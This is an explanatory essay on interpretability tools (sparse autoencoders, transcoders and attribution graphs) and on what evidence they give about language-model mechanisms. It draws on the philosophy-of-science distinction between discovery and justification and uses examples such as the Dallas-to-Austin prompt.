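# Sparse decompositions of language models as sources of hypotheses and as evidence about mechanisms

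## How sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs describe a model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by finding out how its internal parts work. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. People design the training procedure for these models, but nobody writes the computations that training produces, which are encoded in billions of unlabeled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of closing this gap into decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

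Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train on the internal activity of the model under study. They decompose this activity into a short list of active items, many of which a person can name, such as "Texas" or "Korean text". An attribution graph connects these items into a map of how the model arrived at one particular word. These tools can suggest how a model works, but it is less clear whether they can show that it works that way, because the auxiliary network reproduces the model only approximately and may have quirks of its own.

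### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the residual stream or at the input or output of an MLP.

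An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the simplest case, one that replaces negative values with zero), and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the MLP's output. Only a few neurons in language models respond to one recognisable thing, which makes neurons hard to use as units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer, are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

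*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the superposition hypothesis, which now motivates most work on sparse decompositions. The hypothesis is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, they cause interference, meaning that when one property is present, it also slightly changes the readout for every direction that overlaps with its own.

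*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, stores two properties, each either present (1) or absent (0). If only the first is present, *h* is 1; if only the second is, *h* is −1. The positive part of *h* then gives the correct value for the first property, and the positive part of −*h* gives the correct value for the second. This fails when both are present, because *h* is then 0, just as when neither is. If each property occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one input out of ten thousand on average. A linear readout, which doesn't cut off negative values, recovers at most half the variance of either property, however rare they are.

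Rarity therefore makes the packing worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a small network to compress five properties of differing importance into two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

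These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, since they can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated kinds, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition. The superposition hypothesis is better treated as a reason to look for directions instead of neurons than as an established fact about large models.

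Elhage and colleagues use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, but in work on sparse autoencoders it means an entry in a learned dictionary. The two can differ because training a dictionary produces entries whether or not the model represents a property matching each one.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

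$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **x** is an activation, **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant vector. The dictionary holds more directions than **x** has entries, so many different combinations would add up to the same **x**. Sparsity selects among them: for any one activation, only a few of the *f*ᵢ may differ from zero.

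Finding the sparsest exact combination is computationally intractable in general. The SAE approximates it in two steps, an encoder that computes the feature activations and a decoder that adds the directions back up:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

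If **x** has *D* entries and the dictionary has *M* features, *W*_enc has *M* rows and *D* columns, and *W*_dec has *D* rows and *M* columns. The vectors **b**_enc and **b**_dec hold learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row *i* of *W*_enc and entry *i* of **b**_enc determine when feature *i* is active. Column *i* of *W*_dec is the direction **d**ᵢ that the feature writes. A feature consists of this activation rule and this direction.

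Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over a very large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the active features don't reproduce. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total feature activation, and the constant λ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accurate reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues give every **d**ᵢ length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common variant that drops the penalty, keeps the *K* largest feature activations, and sets the rest to zero.

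Neither term in the loss rewards a feature for being understandable to people or for affecting the model's later computation. Researchers found empirically that many features are understandable. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the small model with the polysemantic neuron, whose MLP had 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They chose a simple encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations, whereas an SAE encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

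Training produces numbered features without labels. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. In the automated version that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model compares texts on which the feature is strongly active with texts on which it is not, and names the concept the first group shares. A language model then marks further texts for that concept, and the label's score depends on how well these marks agree with the feature's actual activations.

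### From activations to computations: transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but not how an MLP turns the state before it into the state after it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that this computation is hard to describe in terms of SAE features because each feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For example, an experiment on one prompt can show that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps to activate another feature after it, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature always has this effect.

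Their remedy is the transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate what an MLP layer does, from its input to its output. The architecture is that of an SAE with a small simplification in the encoder:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

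Here **x** is the MLP's input, **z**(**x**) lists the feature activations, TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output, and the last term is again λ times the sum of the feature activations. The target is now the MLP's output instead of **x**.

This lets researchers split the influence of one feature on a later one into two factors. A feature *i* in an early layer contributes *z*ᵢ(**x**) × (**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ) to feature *j* in a later layer at the same token, where **d**ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* writes and **e**ⱼ is the row of the later encoder that activates feature *j*. Only *z*ᵢ(**x**) depends on the prompt, so researchers can examine **d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ, which is fixed by the trained weights, without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary tokens would activate it most directly,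 and these included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. This suggests that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable, but the sample was small and the researchers were the judges, so the result can't establish a finer difference.

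Anthropic's interpretability team went a step further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs built on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In symbols

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

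where **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, **a**^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and **ŷ**^ℓ is the attempt to rebuild **y**^ℓ, the output of the real MLP at layer ℓ. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The matrix *W*_dec^(k→ℓ) holds what the features of layer *k* write to layer ℓ, and the sum runs over layer ℓ and every layer before it. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

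$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The norm ‖*W*_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of feature *i*'s decoder vectors, taken together across all layers, and the researchers choose the constants λ and *c*. Because tanh levels off for large inputs, the penalty is closer to a count of the active features than to a sum of their strengths.

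CLT features write across layers because models often repeat a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT combined the chain into features at layer 1. This makes the maps much shorter, but, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, it also hides the process in a model that really does amplify a signal layer by layer.

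They trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a CLT that allocates a budget of 360 active features per token across the layers.

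### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing the original model's MLP layers with the CLT's reconstructions, leaving the attention layers unchanged, and call the result the replacement model. Its errors compound because each layer receives input that earlier reconstructions have already distorted. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.

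A second version, the local replacement model, removes this discrepancy for one prompt at a time. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, **y**^ℓ − **ŷ**^ℓ, for every layer and token, and add it back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns set how much each token position draws from each of the others, and the denominators are the numbers by which the model divides activations to control their size.

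After these corrections, every activation and output matches the original model exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of the dictionary's quality. A poor CLT would also match exactly, with larger constants. The constants and frozen values would be wrong on any other prompt.

Freezing has a further purpose. Attention patterns and normalisation are nonlinear functions of the activations, and once they are constants, everything that lies between one feature and the next is linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale (2026)*, which applies the same algorithm with single-layer transcoders to the open Qwen-3 models, spells out the consequence: the direct effect of one feature on another has an exact value. A graph can now record these values. It has four kinds of node:

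- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens;
- the active features, one node for each feature at each token position;
- the reconstruction errors;
- the logits of the most likely next tokens.

An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*_s is the activation of the source and *w*_(s→t) is the amount by which one unit of it raises the input to *t*, summed over all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention. All the edges into a feature add up to the number that its activation function receives. A researcher can therefore take any active feature and read off exactly which earlier nodes pushed it above its threshold and by how much.

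Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They influence features and outputs, but nobody can interpret them, and a causal chain traced back to one stops there. They do show where and how strongly the unexplained remainder acts on a given prompt. No node marks what the frozen attention patterns leave unexplained. The graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step of finding the word that last followed "Aunt". Anthropic researchers have since published a way to decompose attention as well, in an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

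Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and collect them in a matrix *A*. Adding up the effects along paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The thresholds are a compromise that the researchers picked by hand.

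A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so people read the feature labels and merge features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. For example, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the three features form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked across the range of situations, and they acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

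Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and both sets of features activate features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

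### A description of a substitute

To test whether the original model works as the graph suggests, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal activation during a run and observe what changes downstream. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a feature's activation to zero. Patching replaces an activation with a different value, often one recorded on another prompt. Steering pushes an activation along a direction and by an amount that the researcher chooses. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated "California" features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

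Such tests are necessary because every node and edge in the graph belongs to the local replacement model, not the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Agreement on the prompt does not guarantee that the two models compute their answers the same way. Even a CLT that reconstructed its training activations perfectly could have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which the replacement responds to perturbations as the original does, and they measure it after training because training does not guarantee it. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly do not treat the graphs alone as conclusive evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs provide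 "hypotheses about mechanisms, which must be validated with perturbation experiments".

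## Discovery and justification, and the kinds of claim at stake

Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as hypotheses that still need validation. They rely on a distinction between how someone came up with a hypothesis and whether there is good reason to believe it, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1930s. If the two questions are separate, an imperfect tool can be a good source of hypotheses about a language model, because the evidence for them comes from later tests. But the distinction has serious critics, and some of their objections apply to sparse dictionaries.

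### Finding an idea and defending it

The terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) left the study of how scientists actually think to psychology, because real thinking is vague and skips steps that a full argument would need. The philosopher's task was to build a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justifiable steps from the scientist's starting point to the scientist's conclusion. He illustrated the difference with a thinker who finds a theorem in one way (the context of discovery) and presents it to the public in another (roughly, the context of justification).

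Karl Popper drew a similar line. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes, he wrote that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis" nor to allow it, any more than inventing a musical theme does. In his view, logical analysis applies only once there is a statement to test. The encyclopedia connects this attitude with a longer shift in which philosophers came to hold that a claim is supported when its consequences match observation, and that its merit does not depend on how it was reached.

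The phrase soon covered several different contrasts. Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis that traces the history of the debate, separates three: making a discovery versus arguing for it in print, inventing a theory versus finding out whether it is true, and the actual history of science versus a normative analysis of it. Reichenbach's own distinction was more complicated than most later uses of it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, points out that his reconstructions had to keep any logical errors the scientist had made, and that judging the argument was a further task outside the distinction. The philosopher Larry Laudan notes that Reichenbach also did not mean two stages in time.

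For judging interpretability tools, the most useful version of the distinction between discovery and justification is the "lean" one from the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene. It separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified. Aufrecht doubts that this is the common core of all earlier versions but agrees that it can be useful.

### What the critics showed

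Norwood Russell Hanson argued that reasoning plays a part before testing begins. In *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) asked whether a logic of discovery exists and observed that the approved answer seemed to be "No". His own answer relied on abduction, a form of inference that Charles Sanders Peirce had described. In abduction, someone meets surprising phenomena, notices that they would be unsurprising if a hypothesis of type *H* were true, and concludes that a hypothesis of type *H* is worth developing.

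Critics replied that this schema accepts too many hypotheses, since many would explain the same phenomena. The schema also mentions *H* in its premises, so it can't explain how anyone first thinks of *H*. In *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, Laudan therefore describes Hanson's abduction as a method for evaluating hypotheses, not for discovering them.

Thomas Kuhn objected to the distinction on historical grounds. One of his examples is oxygen, which by his account chemists discovered between 1774 and 1777. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley obtained the gas independently, but Scheele did not publish his work until after 1777, and Priestley did not recognise the gas as new. Antoine Lavoisier put forward the oxygen theory of combustion in 1777 but still thought of oxygen as a "principle of acidity". Kuhn concluded that no single event was the discovery. He also argued that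 scientists notice an anomaly only because an established theory has given them precise expectations, so what they can find depends on what they already accept. Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, recalled that Kuhn's rejection of the distinction shocked him so much that he stopped reading Kuhn's book before finishing it.

The lean version of the distinction survives both objections, because even when discovery is slow, reasoned and mixed up with testing, we can still ask separately whether the result is true. Thomas Nickles's work on "generative justification" is a stronger challenge. Scientists often support a claim by deriving it from results they have already established, which shows that they could have discovered it that way even if they did not. How a hypothesis was reached can then be part of the evidence for it, provided that the starting point is secure.

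An SAE or transcoder is a poor starting point by this standard, because its reconstruction is imperfect and it may have quirks of its own. A derivation that starts from one gives its conclusion little support.

### Ideas worth pursuing

Scientists have to decide whether to spend time on an idea before they decide whether to accept it. According to Nyrup, Laudan (1977) was the first to discuss these two decisions in print under the names "pursuit" and "acceptance". Laudan wanted to answer the charge that scientists are irrational when they work on a theory with less evidence behind it than its rival. He thought they should accept the theory that has solved the most problems overall and pursue the one that is currently solving problems fastest.

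Peirce had already treated the choice of which hypothesis to test as a question of economy. There are far more hypotheses than anyone can test, and testing takes time, energy and money. A probable hypothesis may deserve an early trial, but so may an improbable one that is easy to test. He wrote that the best hypothesis is "the one which can be the most readily refuted if it is false".

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish the standards for pursuing an idea from those for accepting it. Analogies and rules of thumb are respectable reasons to pursue an idea but weak reasons to accept it. Researchers can also pursue two incompatible ideas at once, even though both can't be true. They do not regard pursuit as merely a relaxed form of acceptance, because a well-supported idea may not be worth more work if it leads nowhere new.

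Sparse dictionaries fit this middle stage well. A dictionary can hold tens of millions of features, so a researcher who picked features at random would rarely find one relevant to a given behaviour. An attribution graph narrows the choice to the features with the most influence on one output in the local replacement model, and gives a rough order for testing them. This is useful as long as the labels and edge weights are right often enough to justify the effort of checking them.

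### What a flawed origin does and does not imply

One researcher might guess that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, works out the state before it names the capital, because a person might do it that way. Another might get the same hypothesis from an attribution graph. Both could test it with the same experiment, by changing the model's representation of the state and checking whether the answer changes.

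Neither the transcoder's imperfection nor the graph's detail is evidence about whether the second researcher is right. The graph identifies particular features at particular tokens and layers as the place to intervene. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a mechanism because an SAE suggested it, or to count the suggestion as initial confirmation.

The origin of a hypothesis can become evidence for it in one way. If researchers tested several hundred hypotheses from attribution graphs and most held up, the next one from the same source would be more likely than a guess to be true before it was tested. But the support would come from the record of tests, which would give only an average success rate. Researchers could not tell from it which new hypotheses were false.

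A missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks a mechanism. If a graph contains no feature for some step, the model may still carry out that step in the part of its activity that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. A researcher who relies only on the dictionary will not think to test for a mechanism missing from it.

### The dictionary also supplies the vocabulary

The strongest objection to applying the distinction here is that researchers who get a hypothesis from a dictionary also state it in the dictionary's terms and test it with the dictionary's features.

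The experiment that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" is an example. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat it as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The original model produces the answer, so if the substitute misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. But the researchers edited features of the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the dependence on the substitute without removing it.

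In this experiment, "Texas" means a group of dictionary directions that people merged because the features seemed to play the same role. The intervention pushes the model's activations along directions from the same dictionary. The variable the model actually uses might be slightly different, such as a bundle of facts about the region around Dallas. The dictionary directions could overlap with that variable enough for the experiment to succeed, and the researchers would still report a finding about "Texas". This resembles Kuhn's point about anomalies, because the terms in which people set up an experiment limit what they can notice in the result.

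Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so another dictionary could describe the same activations with different units. They recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature, circuit or population of neurons, as a hypothesis. One reason comes from neuroscience, where researchers could still decode task variables from population activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. Someone who looked only for selective neurons would have missed how the information was organised.

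Using the same dictionary to form a hypothesis and to test it is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. Testing the claim "something in the model that tracks the state affects the answer" requires the dictionary only to aim the intervention, and a slightly misaimed intervention can still support the claim. The claim "this feature, exactly as the transcoder defines it, is a unit of the model's computation" is much harder to support, because an experiment that edits the feature already assumes that choice of unit. The separation between discovery and justification therefore holds well for loosely worded claims about the model and poorly for claims about the dictionary's own units.

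### From an active feature to a complete account

Statements about mechanisms differ a great deal in how much they assert. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. A transcoder feature with the label "Texas" is active.
2. The model's activations contain the information that the state is Texas.
3. The model uses that information to produce "Austin".
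4. The "Texas" features play a particular role, which is to identify the state whose capital the model has to name.
5. The parts connect in a particular way: "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with the request for a capital to give "Austin".
6. This account is complete, and nothing else in the model matters much to the answer.

Hu and colleagues arrange their principles around gaps of this kind. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problems earlier, and start from the warning that every inference depends on how researchers measured the system. For example, activation patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose. Hu and colleagues present the principles as questions to revisit in any order, so a study needn't establish each claim before moving on to the next.

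Whether a feature is active depends on both the transcoder and the activation, since it means that the encoder computed a number above the feature's threshold. This claim leaves little room for error except in the label, because a feature named "Texas" might actually respond to cities in the southern United States. The claim that the activation contains information about the state is not about the dictionary, and it could be true even if no feature tracks the state.

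The claim can also be true trivially. The word "Dallas" determines the state, so a powerful readout that already encodes geography could extract "Texas" from any activation that records the word. The claim is interesting only if a simple readout recovers the state for many cities.

A system can contain information that plays no part in its behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on the property. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and check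 that later computation changes as expected. The "Sacramento" result is fairly good evidence of this kind, because an intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state.

Showing that a part matters does not show what it does. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there eventually recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't cleanly measure the region's own contribution. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead understate its contribution, because later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

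As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose stating the operation that a part supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it, including predictions about what should stay the same. If the "Texas" features identify the state, then replacing them with "California" features should also change the answer to a question about the state's largest city, to "Los Angeles". If such features merely push the model towards the name of a capital, it would still answer "Sacramento". The original question about the capital can't separate these two accounts because both predict the same answer, which is a common problem with interventions.

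A claim about organisation concerns how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on mice. During a delay before a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain showed preparatory activity. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have established.

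A similar question arises for the Dallas graph, which contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as one through "Texas". Suppressing only the "Texas" features shows the effect while the direct path still works. To find out whether one path can stand in for the other, researchers would have to block each separately and then both together.

Hu and colleagues have no principle for completeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come close to one in *Evaluating Explanations*, where they call a mechanistic explanation valid if it meets four conditions. It must be about the network itself and not, say, the method for sampling words from it. It must be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities inside the model. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous step-by-step chain from cause to behaviour. And it must be falsifiable, yielding predictions that a test could contradict.

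The Dallas account is clearly about the network, and the "Sacramento" test could have contradicted it. Whether the account is ontic depends on whether the transcoder's features correspond to anything in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The causal chain has gaps wherever it reaches an error node or a frozen attention pattern, and pruning deliberately removes more nodes. An attribution graph can therefore support claims about some of the causes of an answer, but it can't by itself support the claim that it contains all of them.

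Validity doesn't settle which of two valid explanations is better, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to the philosophy of science for further criteria. One, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if small edits can't raise the quantity

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where **x**_T is the data to which researchers fitted the explanation and *k*(*E*) measures the explanation's complexity. Accounts built from hand-merged features are at some risk here. If an intervention on a "Texas" group fails, a researcher can add a few features to the group and try again, and each such repair makes the account fit the results better without making it more likely to hold elsewhere.

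Claims at every level also differ in scope. "Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step to 'Austin' on this prompt" is much narrower than "Claude 3.5 Haiku answers two-step geography questions by first finding the intermediate place". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy (its fit to the data available when researchers formed it) from its fruitfulness (its fit to data they obtained later). A broad claim needs fruitfulness, so researchers need to test it on prompts other than those that suggested it.

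Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays constant across conditions and revise the unit of explanation accordingly. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent across training and model scale while the components implementing it changed. If the Dallas mechanism behaves the same way, a claim that the model finds the intermediate state could hold for many prompts even if a claim about particular "Texas" features held for only one.

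## Reconstruction error: what a decomposition leaves out

The reconstruction error of a sparse decomposition is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and its definition does not divide it into parts that a person could label. It might contain features that a larger dictionary would learn, activity that does not consist of sparse features, or the encoder's mistakes about which features are active and how strongly. How much an explanation loses by leaving it out depends on its size and its effect on later layers.

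### How much a dictionary misses

The most direct measure is the normalised reconstruction error, which is the squared error relative to the MLP outputs that a transcoder is trained to reconstruct. For their largest CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged across layers. The error was nearly twice as high on Haiku even though its dictionary had three times as many features. In both models, the error fell as the dictionaries grew.

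These figures measure each layer's reconstruction when the CLT receives the original model's activations, the only kind it was trained on. In the replacement model, errors compound from layer to layer, so the CLT receives input unlike its training data. This helps to explain why the replacement model matches the original model's next-token prediction only 50 per cent of the time, even though the reconstruction error is 11.5 per cent. The test is also strict, because a bad error at any layer can spoil the output. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

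Next-token agreement can't measure the quality of an attribution graph, because the local replacement model matches the original by construction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced two scores for how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the average share of each node's input that comes from features and token embeddings instead of error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that run entirely through features.

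A random walk backwards through the graph shows how the scores are related. The walk starts at the output and repeatedly steps to one of the current node's sources, with probability proportional to the absolute weight of the connecting edge. It ends at a token embedding or an error node, because neither has incoming edges. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding. The completeness score is roughly the probability that a single step avoids an error node.

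For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37. The two are almost equally good at any one step, but paths through single-layer transcoders are longer. On the prompt about Copenhagen, these paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the CLT. If error nodes supply a fifth of the influence at every step, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four. Much of the CLT's advantage on the replacement score therefore seems to come from its shorter paths, which may skip steps that the original model takes.

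Pruning a graph leaves out more, because the removed nodes then count as error. For a prompt that asks for another acronym, a graph of 236 nodes has a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning settings reduce it to 55 nodes, which makes it much easier to read but lowers the score to 0.70.

### Newer dictionaries

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much better figures for single-layer transcoders on four Qwen-3 models, with the replacement model's most likely token matching the original's on 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of prompts. This is not evidence that transcoders now reproduce these models on general text. The test used only 50 prompts for each of three narrow tasks, such as deciding whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and each prompt ended partway through a fixed output format. The paper also doesn't state whether the replacement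 models kept the error terms, and keeping them would make near-perfect agreement automatic.

Prompt length also affects the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, completeness and replacement scores for graphs of 300 whole conversations both rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more feature nodes. Scores from prompts of very different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

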